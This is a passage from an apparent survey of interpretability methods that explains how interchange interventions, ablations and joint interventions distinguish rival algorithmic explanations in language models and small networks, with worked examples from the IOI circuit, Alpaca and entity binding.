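Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, studied Alpaca, an early instruction-following model with 7 billion parameters. Their prompt gives a price range and a price, and tells the model to say yes only if the price falls inside the range. Alpaca gets 85% of these prompts right. Wu and colleagues proposed four algorithms it might be using:

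| Algorithm | Variable | When the answer is yes |
|---|---|---|
| Left Boundary | Whether the price is above the lower limit | The variable is true and the price is below the upper limit |
| Left and Right Boundary | One true-or-false variable for each limit | Both variables are true |
| Mid-point Distance | The middle of the range | The price is within half the range's width of the middle |
| Bracket Identity | The range itself | The price lies in the range |

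All four algorithms solve the task perfectly, so ordinary prompts can't distinguish them. An ablation would hardly do better, since each algorithm implies only that erasing its variable lowers accuracy. Wu and colleagues used swaps, not ablations, in their main experiments.

A numerical example shows how swaps distinguish the algorithms. The base input has a range of 2.00 to 6.00 and a price of 2.20, so the normal answer is yes. The last three columns give the answer each algorithm predicts after its variable takes the donor's value.

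| Donor range | Donor price | Left Boundary | Mid-point Distance | Bracket Identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.00 to 9.00 | 7.00 | Yes | No | No |
| 2.50 to 5.50 | 4.00 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2.00 to 6.00 | 1.00 | No | Yes | Yes |

With the first donor, Left Boundary predicts no change, because the price is above the lower limit in both prompts. Under Bracket Identity, the model would compare 2.20 with a range of 5.00 to 9.00 and answer "no". The correct answer to both prompts is "yes", so a "no" would be hard to explain unless the model had combined the donor's range with the base's price.

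Left and Right Boundary isn't in the table because it predicts the same result as Left Boundary for every swap of the left variable. It only adds a claim about a second variable, so the two algorithms are compatible and the experiment didn't need to distinguish between them.

To run the swaps, Wu and colleagues used an optimiser to find which part of an activation held each variable, separately for each algorithm. The optimiser rotated the activation's 4,096 numbers onto new axes, then adjusted the rotation and the number of axes to swap until the network's outputs matched the algorithm's predictions as closely as possible. The researchers repeated this at seven layers, for every token from the first digit of the price to the end of the prompt. Each algorithm's score therefore comes from the location where its predictions best matched the network's outputs.

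| Algorithm | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Left Boundary | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Left and Right Boundary | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Mid-point Distance | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Bracket Identity | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The last column matters because a swap that does nothing still scores a point whenever the algorithm predicts an unchanged answer, which happens more often for the lower two algorithms. Relative to the score of a swap that does nothing, the boundary algorithms gained 0.36 to 0.40 and the other two gained 0.10 to 0.12. The same search on a network with random weights, which can't do the task, reached scores as high as 0.69, so a score near 0.70 is weak evidence that a network uses the algorithm.

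Wu and colleagues ran another test to see whether the result would generalise, and it separates the algorithms more directly. They trained the search again with the same range, 5.49 to 8.49, in every prompt. Base and donor then share a range and a midpoint, so Bracket Identity and Mid-point Distance predict that their swaps will never change the answer. Left Boundary predicts a changed answer for about 41% of pairs if prices are spread evenly between 0 and 9.99. Left Boundary's IIA was 0.94, and the same rotation scored 0.95 on prompts with a range of 2.51 to 5.51. Alpaca therefore has activations that differ between prompts with the same range and affect its answer as Left Boundary predicts.

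The experiment counts against Bracket Identity only in the sense that Alpaca doesn't seem to carry the range forward as a single unit to the tokens where it compares the price with the limits. Alpaca reads the two limits before the price, and the search didn't cover the tokens where the limits appear, so the model could still hold the whole range there.

### Does the IOI circuit mark a name or a position?

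In the IOI prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the signal from the S-Inhibition heads might mean "avoid John" or "avoid the second of the two names". Either would lead the Name Movers to Mary.

When Wang and colleagues patched in this signal from sentences with unrelated names, the Name Movers attended more to the first "John" and the logit difference fell. A sentence with no repeated name supplies neither a name nor a position to avoid, so the patch works like an ablation and both accounts predict its result.

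The donors that separate the accounts change one of the two and keep the other. The table compares each account's prediction for two such donors with the average logit difference for donors of that kind. A positive number means the model prefers Mary.

| Donor | If the heads mark a name | If the heads mark a position | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" | Mary | John | −0.99 |
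| "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" | John | Mary | 1.77 |

In the first donor, John is still the repeated name but now comes first. A model that avoids the base sentence's first name, Mary, answers John, as GPT-2 small did on average. The second donor's result also favours position. But a pure position signal would have given about −3.55 and 3.55, so neither simple account fits the swap results.

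The result was cleaner for the heads that feed the S-Inhibition heads, which supply the position and almost none of the name. When Wang and colleagues swapped in these earlier heads' outputs from donors with a different position, the logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as when they swapped the S-Inhibition heads themselves. Donors with different names in the same positions produced less than 8% of that fall. The S-Inhibition heads probably read the name directly from the second "John", the token they attend to most.

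### Why the site of the swap matters

Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, returned to Wang and colleagues' algorithm and scored it by IIA at two sites. One swap replaced what the Name Movers send to the output, and the other replaced what the S-Inhibition heads send to the Name Movers. Senthil Kumar ran both on three versions of GPT-2 small:

- the unmodified model
- a circuit that a standard search found in the unmodified model, with the connections outside it ablated
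- a "condensed" circuit, made by removing connections a few at a time and retraining the model slightly after each cut, so that fewer connections carry the behaviour

| What the swap replaces | Condensed circuit | Searched circuit | Unmodified model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name Movers' signal to the output | 0.995 | 0.985 | 0.995 |
| S-Inhibition heads' signal to the Name Movers | 0.930 | 0.735 | 0.645 |

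The swaps at the Name Movers hardly distinguish the three versions. Like the last-layer swaps in the Pythia models, they transfer a finished answer, so any algorithm that ends with these heads would score well. The S-Inhibition swap distinguishes the versions because it tests an intermediate step.

This experiment compares three networks on one algorithm, unlike the Alpaca study, which compared four algorithms on one network. It doesn't show that the unmodified model uses some other algorithm. That model's score of 0.645 is far above the 0.01 that Senthil Kumar obtained by swapping heads with no known role. The score probably falls short because other routes in the full model, such as the Backup Name Movers, still carry the base's signal after the swap.

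Size also explains part of the difference between the two circuits. In three runs, Senthil Kumar cut the searched circuit down to the same number of connections as the condensed circuit, and it still did the task in only one of them. In that run it scored 0.845 and the condensed circuit scored 0.965, a smaller gap than the one in the table.

### How does a model find the item that goes with a name?

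Suppose a prompt contains the list "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea" and then asks what Tim loves. The model has to find the item that belongs with Tim. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, compared three ways of doing this:

- **Positional:** the model works out that Tim is in the fourth pair and returns the item from the fourth pair.
- **Lexical:** the model looks for the pair that contains the word "Tim" and returns its item.
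- **Reflexive:** an earlier step has already located "tea" and passed on a pointer to that word, which the model now follows.

Earlier work had favoured the positional account, mostly on the evidence of very short lists.

Some ablations can't distinguish between the three mechanisms. In one model, Gur-Arieh and colleagues stopped the last token from attending to the queried word in the question and to the token after it, and accuracy fell from 98% to 8%. Each mechanism depends on information about the queried word, so the drop would be expected under any of them.

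The swap replaced the residual stream at the last token, just before the layer where the model retrieves the answer. The donor list was "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea", and the donor question was what Ann loves.

| What the swap brings from the donor | What it picks out in the base | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Positional: second pair | Joe's pair | Jam |
| Lexical: the word "Ann" | Ann's pair | Ale |
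| Reflexive: a pointer to "pie" | The word "pie" | Pie |
| Nothing relevant | Tim's pair | Tea |

A single swap therefore leads to a different answer for each mechanism, and to another if the swap has no effect. Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran swaps of this kind on nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and no single mechanism accounted for all the answers. With 20 groups in the list, the positional mechanism controlled the answer when it pointed to the first or last group. When it pointed to a group in the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers. Many of the other answers named an item from a group close to the predicted one, so the model may have represented position only roughly.

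The lexical and reflexive mechanisms compensated, and which mattered more depended on word order. A token can only use information from tokens before it, so in "Tim loves tea" the model can't store "tea" alongside "Tim". If the question is "Who loves tea?", the lexical mechanism can't find "Tim" by searching for "tea", and the model relies mainly on the reflexive mechanism's pointer. When the answer comes last in its group, the model relies mainly on the lexical mechanism.

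Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three mechanisms into one formula for the score of each group's item:

score = positional term + lexical term + reflexive term

The positional term is a bell curve around the group the position points to, and it is wider for groups in the middle. Each of the other terms adds a fixed amount to a single item. To fit the formula, they ran 150 swaps for each of the 8,000 ways to point the three mechanisms at 20 groups. They then compared its predicted probabilities with the model's on held-out combinations, using a similarity score from 0 to 1. The formula scored 0.95 on average, while a purely positional rule scored 0.44.

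That comparison understates how well position alone predicts the model's behavior. The positional rule puts all its probability on one item, so near misses lower its score sharply, while even equal probabilities for all 20 items score 0.50. Using the bell curve for position without the other two terms gives an average of about 0.76. The rise from 0.76 to 0.95 is therefore the fairer measure of what the lexical and reflexive mechanisms add.

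### A pointer or the answer itself?

The donor with Ann and the pie doesn't rule out one rival explanation, that the swap copied a finished answer. The donor's own answer is "pie", so the model would say "pie" in that case too. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore built donors whose answer, such as "cod", doesn't occur in the base prompt. The model would say "cod" if the swap copied a finished answer, whereas a pointer to "cod" would have no target in the base prompt.

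The model didn't answer "cod" after a swap at the usual layer, but it did after a swap one layer later, when retrieval had begun. The later swap showed that the model could output a word missing from the prompt, so the first result is unlikely to reflect a general tendency to avoid such words and is good evidence for a pointer.

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, used a single donor story to separate a pointer from an answer. In their stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink, and the question asks what one of them believes a container holds. In the base story, the drinks are beer and then coffee, and the answer is coffee. The donor story introduces the characters and containers in the opposite order and uses new drinks, so its answer is the first drink, tea.

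One experiment swapped the residual stream at the last token of the prompt in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. If the residual stream there holds the finished answer, the model should output "tea". If it holds a pointer to the first drink, the model should output "beer", which is the wrong answer for both stories. Across 80 pairs, swaps at layers 34 to 52 consistently produced "beer", and swaps after layer 56 produced "tea". The model therefore seems to hold a position and then look up the drink between layers 52 and 56.

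This clear result for position fits the mixed result for longer lists. With only two drinks, one is first and the other is last, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the positional mechanism strongest in those two positions.

An ablation can also separate the two accounts if it cuts a route that only one of them requires. In the reflexive account, the queried word in the question has to fetch the pointer from the list, while in the lexical account it already contains everything needed for the search. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used questions that depend on the reflexive mechanism and blocked the queried word's attention to its earlier occurrence and the token after it. Accuracy fell to 6%. For questions where the model can use the lexical mechanism, they blocked the queried word's attention to every item and name in the list, and accuracy stayed at 90%.

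### A dispute that turned on other evidence

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied much smaller networks, with one hidden layer, in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*. The networks take two permutations (reorderings of a set of items) and output the permutation that results from applying one after the other. Five items have 120 permutations. Earlier that year, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda had explained networks of the same design with a different algorithm.

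Chughtai and colleagues' account, as Stander and colleagues describe it, uses matrices. Mathematicians can assign a matrix ρ(a) to each permutation a so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the permutations. An assignment that can't be split into smaller ones is an irreducible representation. On this account, the network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them, and picks the permutation c with the highest value of

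trace of ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c⁻¹)

where the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries and c⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes c. The value is highest when c is the right answer.

Stander and colleagues propose that the network instead applies many simple tests to the answer, such as whether it puts item 5 in first place. The permutations that pass such a test form a coset. With five items and five places, there are 25 such tests, and their results together identify the permutation.

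The simplest example is a neuron that tests whether the answer is odd, meaning that producing it takes an odd number of two-item exchanges. Combining two permutations gives an odd result when exactly one of them is odd. The neuron receives +1 if the first permutation is even and −1 if it is odd, and the signs are reversed for the second. The two inputs add up to 0 when the answer is even, and to 2 or −2 when it is odd. The network then sets negative sums to 0, so this neuron detects only half of the odd answers, and other neurons have to detect the rest.

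Both groups ran ablations and found that the parts they had identified were responsible for the network's performance. When Stander and colleagues removed all neurons that didn't match a coset, nothing changed in 126 of 128 networks, and accuracy fell to 99% and 98% in the other two. But the weights that match cosets also match particular irreducible representations, so the network would need them under either account. Stander and colleagues also prove that the output scores should correlate with the matrix formula even if the network only counts shared cosets.

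They base their case for cosets on other evidence:

- Over 99.2% of neurons showed some match to the cosets of a subgroup, and for most of them the neuron's input was almost constant within each coset. The matrix account gives no reason to expect this.
- Neurons that respond to the same coset have similar output weights, with an average correlation of 81.4%. Neurons that respond to different cosets of the same general type often share a representation, but their average correlation is −0.2%.
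- They found no sign that the network stores or multiplies matrices, apart from the one-number representation for odd and even.
- Replacing the network's nonlinear step with an absolute value left accuracy at 100% and reduced the average loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. The coset account explains the improvement, because an absolute value turns −2 into 2 and lets one neuron detect every odd answer.

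The last of these is an intervention that tests a prediction, but it changes the network's design instead of swapping in an activation from a donor. It is also weaker evidence than a direct contradiction, because the matrix account makes no clear prediction about absolute values.

Some of Stander and colleagues' other interventions don't separate the accounts. Reversing the sign of everything the network computes from one of the two permutations reduced accuracy to 0%, while reversing the sign for both left it at 100%. They expected this from the way coset neurons cancel, but the matrix account also predicts it, because (−ρ(a))(−ρ(b)) equals ρ(a)ρ(b), while a single minus sign gives the right answer the lowest score instead of the highest.

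For a similar reason, an obvious swap would not distinguish the two accounts. Replacing the network's whole representation of the first permutation with a donor's should produce the donor's first permutation combined with the base's second, whether the network stores matrices or coset memberships. A more useful swap would replace only the activations of the neurons for one coset, such as "item 5 in first place". The coset account predicts that this will mainly affect the scores of the 24 permutations in that coset relative to the others. The matrix account, as Stander and colleagues describe it, has no variable for a single coset, so its defenders would have to add one before they could predict the result.

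Stander and colleagues make a strong case, but they are one side of the dispute, and part of their argument is that they couldn't reproduce the other side's findings.

### How to choose donors that separate rivals

The successful cases follow the same procedure:

1. Write each rival as an algorithm with a named variable, and decide which activations would hold that variable.
2. For each possible pair of base and donor, work out the output that each rival predicts after the swap.
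3. Keep the pairs on which the predictions differ.
4. Run the swaps and score each rival on those pairs.

The third step matters because pairs on which two rivals agree can raise the false one's IIA without testing it against the other.

The number of possible outputs limits how many rival algorithms one donor can separate. A yes-or-no answer can split the rivals into only two groups, so separating three price algorithms takes at least two donors. The question about Tim has many possible answers, and one donor was enough to give each of the three mechanisms a different answer.

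It also helps if no rival predicts the normal answer of either the base or the donor. The base's answer is then a sign that the swap had no effect, and the donor's answer is a sign that the swap copied a finished result. In the list with Ann and the pie, no rival predicted the base's answer, but at least one predicted the donor's, which is why Gur-Arieh and colleagues needed the cod.

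## Is swapping one component at a time enough?

The swaps that distinguished between named algorithms mostly replaced one component, or one group of components, and let the rest of the network recompute. If swapping head X moves the logit difference by 0.5, researchers describing the circuit usually treat 0.5 as X's contribution, even when an earlier head has changed too. Kadu and colleagues show that single-component swaps generally can't test this assumption. Testing it requires a joint intervention, which sets two or more components to chosen values in the same run.

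### The states that single swaps reach

Take two components, A and B, where A's output feeds B. Kadu and colleagues summarise each output by one number, a for A and b for B. A hypothesis is then a formula that predicts the network's output from a and b, so two algorithms that lead to the same formula count as one hypothesis. They define two sets:

- The **reachable set** contains every pair (a, b) that the experiment's interventions produce.
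- The **blind space** contains every difference between two allowed hypotheses that equals zero throughout the reachable set.

If the difference between two hypotheses lies in the blind space, they predict the same result for every run of the experiment. A researcher can check for this using only the recorded activations, before looking at any output.

The experimenter chooses the value of a, but when A changes, the network determines where b ends up. Suppose the connection is b = ma + c, and the components' normal values on the base input are a₀ and b₀. Patching A produces states of the form (a, ma + c), because B recomputes. Patching B produces states of the form (a₀, b), because A comes earlier and keeps its normal value. Now consider the term

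(a − a₀)(b − ma − c)

Substituting the two kinds of state gives:

- patching A: (a − a₀)(ma + c − ma − c) = (a − a₀) × 0 = 0
- patching B: (a₀ − a₀)(b − ma₀ − c) = 0 × (b − ma₀ − c) = 0

The term is zero in every state that single swaps reach, so a hypothesis makes the same predictions for those swaps if any multiple of the term is added to it.

For a numerical example, let b = 2a + 1 and a₀ = 1, so b₀ = 3. The simple hypothesis is that the output equals a + b. The rival hypothesis is that it equals a + b + (a − 1)(b − 2a − 1).

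| Intervention | a | b | Simple hypothesis | Rival hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Set A to 3, let B recompute | 3 | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| Set B to 6 | 1 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Set A to 3, hold B at 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | −2 |
| Set A to 3 and B to 6 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 7 |

The hypotheses predict the same output in the first three rows and would do so for any other single swap. They differ on whether B's effect depends on A. Moving B from 3 to 6 adds 3 to the output under both hypotheses when A is at its normal value, but when A is 3, it adds 3 under the simple hypothesis and 9 under the rival. Better donors wouldn't help, because swapping A or B alone can't produce the states in the last two rows.

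### How much can hide

How complicated a hidden difference has to be depends on the connection. Kadu and colleagues measure complexity by polynomial degree, the highest total power in any term, so that ab has degree 2. They prove the following for idealised pairs of components:

| Connection from A to B | Lowest degree of a hidden difference |
|---|---|
| Affine (b = ma + c) | 2 |
| Normalisation (two common types) | 5 |
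| Softmax or sigmoid gate | None at any degree |

A polynomial stays hidden only if it has the factor (a − a₀), which is zero whenever the experimenter patches B. It must also have a factor that is zero along the curve B follows when the experimenter patches A. If the connection is affine, this second factor is b − ma − c, which has degree 1, so the product has degree 2.

Normalisation divides a value by a measure of the vector's overall size. In the cases analysed, B follows a curve of the form b = β + ωa ÷ √(κa² + ε), where the Greek letters are constants. Removing the square root gives

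(b − β)²(κa² + ε) − ω²a² = 0

The left side has degree 4, and multiplying it by (a − a₀) gives degree 5. Softmax, which turns a head's query-key matches into attention weights, contains exponentials, and so does the sigmoid gate. The only polynomial that is zero everywhere on either curve is the zero polynomial.

The result for softmax and gates covers only polynomial hypotheses. For any connection b = e(a), the term (a − a₀)(b − e(a)) is zero in every state that single swaps reach. With softmax, this term contains an exponential, so a polynomial class excludes it. If a researcher allows such formulas, single swaps again cannot distinguish hypotheses that differ by this term. The proof also assumes a continuous range of replacement values. With a finite number of tested values, some nonzero polynomial of high enough degree is always zero in every tested state, so the tests cannot detect it.

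For affine connections, Kadu and colleagues also calculate how much of a class of hypotheses lies in the blind space. A cubic formula (degree 3 or less) in two variables has ten coefficients. Patching one component moves the state along a line, where a cubic has four coefficients, so two lines give eight constraints. Both lines pass through the network's normal state, so only seven of those constraints are independent. The other three of the ten dimensions, or 30%, are in the blind space.

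| Components | Dimensions of the cubic class | Constrained by single swaps | Hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 7 | 30.0% |
| 3 | 20 | 10 | 50.0% |
| 4 | 35 | 13 | 62.9% |
| 5 | 56 | 16 | 71.4% |

A joint design that tests every combination of four values per component reveals every difference within the cubic class. It needs only 16 combinations for two components, but 1,024 for five.

### Letting B respond, or holding it fixed

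An experimenter who patches A can either let B recompute or clamp B at its normal value. Letting B recompute measures A's total effect, including the part that passes through B, while clamping B measures only A's direct effect. Each design can detect a difference that the other misses.

Clamping produces the states (a, b₀) instead of (a, ma + c), so the simplest term it misses is (a − a₀)(b − b₀). In the numerical example, that term equals (3 − 1)(7 − 3) = 8 when the experimenter sets A to 3 and lets B recompute, so the recompute design detects it. The term that the recompute design misses equals (3 − 1)(3 − 7) = −8 when the experimenter sets A to 3 and holds B at 3, so clamping detects it.

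Kadu and colleagues call such designs incomparable. Both impose seven constraints on the cubic class, so counting constraints can't rank them. As adding queries can only shrink the set of perfect explanations, running both designs is better than running either. Together they leave one of the ten dimensions hidden, the multiples of

(a − a₀)(b − ma − c)(b − b₀)

The two designs coincide only when m = 0, because then B doesn't respond to A. In trained models, m is close to 0 for many pairs of components, at least when Kadu and colleagues summarise each output by how much it favours one answer over the other. They therefore searched for summaries under which B responds strongly. In 103 of 170 runs, each design then seemed to miss something that the other detected. But when they took the summary from a run with a different random seed, the recompute design showed a weakness in only 26 of 120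 runs. The choice of summary had probably exaggerated the gap, so the evidence that incomparability matters in practice is weaker than the proof that it exists.

### Two precedents from outside AI

Philosophers and statisticians have studied the same limitation for causal experiments in general. Eberhardt (2013), in *Experimental Indistinguishability of Causal Structures*, describes two models with three observed variables, x, y and z, which can each be 0 or 1. In both models, x affects y and y affects z, but x also affects z directly in only one of them. The models also include two unobserved variables, u and v. The variable u affects x and z, and v affects y and z.

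The two models imply exactly the same probabilities when nobody intervenes or when an experimenter sets any single observed variable. They differ only when the experimenter sets x and y together. With x at 0 and y at 1, the probability that z is 1 is 0.7775 in the model with the direct effect and 0.8 in the other.

In Eberhardt's example, a single intervention hides the direct effect. Suppose the experimenter sets y to 1 and looks at the cases where x happens to be 0. In the model with the direct effect, z is then 1 with probability 0.74 if u is 1, and 0.815 if u is 0. Because u influences x, u is 0 in 80% of these cases, so the overall probability is 0.2 × 0.74 + 0.8 × 0.815 = 0.8, the same as in the other model. If the experimenter also sets x to 0, x no longer depends on u. In that case u is 0 only half the time, and the probability becomes (0.74 + 0.815) ÷ 2 = 0.7775.

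Eberhardt shows that single interventions are enough if every relation is linear, even with unobserved common causes. Suppose a unit change in x changes y by p, a unit change in y changes z by q, and a unit change in x also directly changes z by r. The total effect of x on z is then pq + r. Intervening on x alone gives p and the total effect, intervening on y alone gives q, and subtracting pq from the total gives r.

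This is compatible with Kadu and colleagues' finding that differences are hardest to detect when the connection is affine. They assume only that B is an affine function of A, and allow the output to depend on a and b in more complicated ways. Eberhardt's assumption also covers the output, which rules out products such as (a − a₀)(b − ma − c). Under both results, a researcher must either assume there are no interactions or intervene on several variables at once.

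The comparison has limits, because Eberhardt's problem comes from unobserved common causes, whereas an experimenter can record every activation in a neural network. Eberhardt constructed another model whose direct effect no experiment on x, y and z could reveal, even one that set two of them at once. Eberhardt's *Direct Cause* shows that a very similar model depends on an exact balance between its probabilities, which randomly chosen values would almost never have. It is also unclear how often such coincidences occur.

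The second precedent is an experiment on mice, which Hu and colleagues recommend as an example for interpretability research. Mice learned to lick left or right after a short delay. During the delay, neurons in the premotor cortex of both hemispheres carried activity that predicted which way the mouse would lick. There were three candidate explanations:

- each hemisphere maintains its activity by itself
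- both hemispheres hold the same information, and either can stand in for the other
- the two hemispheres depend on each other to maintain the activity

Li, Daie and colleagues (2016), in *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, briefly silenced one hemisphere, and its activity quickly recovered. This counts against the first explanation, because a hemisphere that depended only on its own activity could not have recovered the lost information. That information could have come from the other hemisphere or from elsewhere in the brain. When they silenced both hemispheres, the activity didn't recover, which points to the other hemisphere as the source. They also cut the fibres connecting the hemispheres and found that each could maintain its activity without the other, which counts against the third explanation. The hemispheres are therefore partly redundant, and the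 connection between them lets one restore the other's activity.

Later work found that this description doesn't fit every animal. Chen, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *Modularity and robustness of frontal cortical networks*, recorded from both hemispheres while silencing one. In some mice the other hemisphere kept its information, as redundancy predicts. In others, silencing the left hemisphere also eliminated the information in the right, and neither recovered. The direction of this dependence reversed when the researchers trained mice with the touch stimulus on the other side of the face. Averaging over all the mice would have suggested a single organisation that some of them didn't have.

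### How visible are interactions in trained models?

In a real transformer, B's response to A isn't exactly linear. To see how much this nonlinearity helps, Kadu and colleagues analysed 185 runs on five tasks in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. In each run, they moved the outputs of two attention layers towards their values on 32 donor prompts, by seven different amounts, first one layer at a time and then both together.

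Single-site patching did not completely hide any cubic difference in any of the 185 runs. The recomputed values of b scattered around the fitted line, so the hidden term was small but not zero. A small difference is still hard to detect, so Kadu and colleagues compared the term's mean square on the states from single-site patching and from joint patching. They estimated a₀, m and c from half of the recorded states and measured the term on the other half. Its mean square was over ten times larger under joint patching in 171 of the 185 runs.

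Some randomly chosen terms came close to the threshold of ten, so it is not very demanding by itself. Comparing the predicted term with random terms is a better test, and its ratio was higher than 95% of theirs in 180 runs. Modelling B's response to A also helped. The simpler term (a − a₀)(b − b₀), which ignores that response, passed the threshold in 144 runs.

Kadu and colleagues had inspected these runs before settling on the analysis, and many of the runs share prompts. They sorted the runs into 38 groups by model, task and prompt, and in 28 of them every run passed the threshold. The comparison also depends on how far the experimenter moves each output. The single-site patches went up to half a step beyond the donor's value. When the joint patches stopped at the donor's value, 105 runs seemed to contain some difference that joint patching constrained less well than single-site patching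 did. When both used the same range, that number fell to 9.

These ratios describe how easily an experiment could detect an interaction if there were one. They don't show that the models have any.

### Does the Name Mover's effect carry over?

To measure an interaction directly, Kadu and colleagues returned to the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. Here A is an S-Inhibition head, B is a Name Mover head, and the output Y is the logit difference. They define the four-point transport contrast as

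T(u, v) = [Y(u, v) − Y(u, normal)] − [Y(normal, v) − Y(normal, normal)]

where u and v are replacement outputs for A and B. The first bracket is B's effect after A has changed, and the second is B's effect while A is normal. If the contrast is zero, B's effect carries over, or "transports". In the numerical example above, the contrast is (9 − 6) − (7 − 4) = 0 under the simple hypothesis and (7 + 2) − (7 − 4) = 6 under the rival.

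Ordinary patching gives only the second bracket. When an experimenter patches A alone, B recomputes, so that run gives neither Y(u, v) nor Y(u, normal). Computing the contrast therefore requires two extra runs for each pair of replacements, one with A changed and B held at its normal value, and one with both changed.

The researchers paired four S-Inhibition heads with three Name Movers on three prompts, giving 36 combinations. They analysed the 31 that ran without error and whose output varied enough to measure, testing 256 joint states in each. They measured the size of the contrast in each combination as a root mean square over the joint states. The median size was 0.007 logits, or 2.62% of the Name Mover's typical effect of about 0.32 logits. The contrast was larger in some states, and in a typical combination its largest value was 17.4% of the typical effect.

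So the simple additive reading held under the stronger test. On these states, the joint effect of the two heads nearly equals the S-Inhibition head's effect with the Name Mover clamped, plus the Name Mover's own effect. The single-site data could not have established this. A cubic formula fitted to those data predicted the contrasts with a median error of 7.45 logits, compared with 0.010 for predicting zero.

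They then registered a replication before collecting its data, with 24 new prompts from eight sentence templates. It had two criteria for a small contrast:

- The typical contrast should be below 0.10 logits.
- It should also be below 1% of the Name Mover's full range of effects in the experiment.

All eight templates met both criteria. The first was lenient, because its limit was more than ten times the earlier median. The second was more informative, although 1% of the full range is about 6.5% of the typical effect.

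A third criterion compared these pairs with controls, in which early heads with no known role in the task replaced the S-Inhibition heads. The contrasts for the controls were so small that rounding errors could account for much of them. Only 111 of 268 control measurements were more than ten times the rounding error, compared with all 281 for the published pairs. The registered rule required 90% in both groups, so the comparison is unresolved. Kadu and colleagues had required every criterion to pass, so they still describe the transport result as exploratory.

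The missing comparison weakens any claim that the interaction is special to this circuit more than it weakens the claim that the interaction is small. The 281 clear measurements show that the interaction isn't exactly zero, and the eight templates show that it is usually small. Even a successful comparison would have been hard to interpret, since the control heads are in layers 0 to 3 and the S-Inhibition heads are in layers 7 and 8.

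In Wang and colleagues' account, the S-Inhibition heads act mainly by influencing what the Name Movers write. Fixing the Name Mover's output also blocks this route, so the result concerns only how the rest of the network combines the two outputs once both are fixed.

### Larger interactions in the same circuit

Other measurements on the IOI circuit found large interactions. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) used a contrast of the same form in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, but A was everything in the network that bypasses the head under study. They switched this whole background between an ordinary IOI prompt and one with three unrelated names.

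The measured effect of head 9 in layer 9, a Name Mover, depended heavily on the background. On the ordinary prompt, replacing the head's output with its value from the unrelated prompt lowered the logit difference by 0.29. On the unrelated prompt, inserting the head's ordinary output raised it by 2.58. The interaction is the difference between these two effects, −2.28 logits. Among the 144 heads, this one would rank 12th based on the first experiment alone and first based on the second alone.

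This doesn't contradict the transport result, which came from changing one S-Inhibition head at a time instead of the whole background. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also measured interactions between pairs of heads, but they let the later head recompute when they patched only the earlier one, so their figures include the earlier head's effect on the later head's output. For example, patching a Negative Name Mover normally raised the logit difference by 1.25, but by only 0.62 when one S-Inhibition head was already patched. A natural explanation is that the Negative Name Mover had already recomputed and was writing less against the right answer. Clamping its output would have excluded this effect.

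Single effects can be an even poorer guide to what happens when researchers remove large groups of heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of three groups with their values on unrelated prompts:

| Heads replaced | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 118 heads outside the published circuit | 1.44 |
| The 26 heads of the circuit | 4.75 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

Replacing all the heads lowered the logit difference less than replacing the circuit alone did. If the effects added up, the drop would have been 6.19. The heads outside the circuit raise the logit difference when the circuit is intact and lower it when the circuit is replaced. Neither of the first two rows could show this reversal by itself.

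The donor also affects how large an interaction appears. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction is limited by how sharply the later layers curve and by the product of how far the donor moves the component and how far it moves the background. With donors that only exchanged the two names, ranking the heads by the effect of removing them gave nearly the same order as ranking by the effect of restoring them (a correlation of 0.92). With unrelated names, the correlation fell to 0.51. Similar donors therefore make single-swap results safer to combine, but they can also cause components to be missed. With the exchanged names, all four of the circuit's induction heads, which help to detect the repeated name, dropped out of the top 26 because the name is repeated in both prompts.

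## Which rival explanations survive even swaps?

Joint interventions can reveal an interaction that single swaps miss. Still, two explanations of the same network can both correctly predict the output of every swap, giving each an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%, even though they describe different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

### Every explanation of a tiny network

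If a network is small enough, researchers can count all the explanations that pass. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) counts them for networks that compute logic gates. The main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. An explanation has to specify which simpler gates, such as AND and OR, the network combines, and which neurons hold the results.

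In one search, Méloux and colleagues started with circuits. They listed every set of neurons and connections that links the inputs to the output, and ran each set with the rest of the network removed. Of these, 85 computed XOR perfectly. For each one, they went through the neurons layer by layer and listed the logic gates that matched the neurons' activations. This gave an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

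The other search started with two algorithms that build XOR from simpler gates. It looked for groups of neurons that could hold each intermediate result and scored the candidates with swaps. Across both algorithms, 159 mappings had an IIA of 100%, not counting any mapping contained in a larger perfect one.

| Count | What an explanation had to do | Relies on swaps |
|---|---|---|
| 85 circuits | Compute XOR with the rest of the network removed | No |
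| 535.8 interpretations per circuit | Match the recorded activations | No |
| 159 mappings | Predict the output of every swap | Yes |

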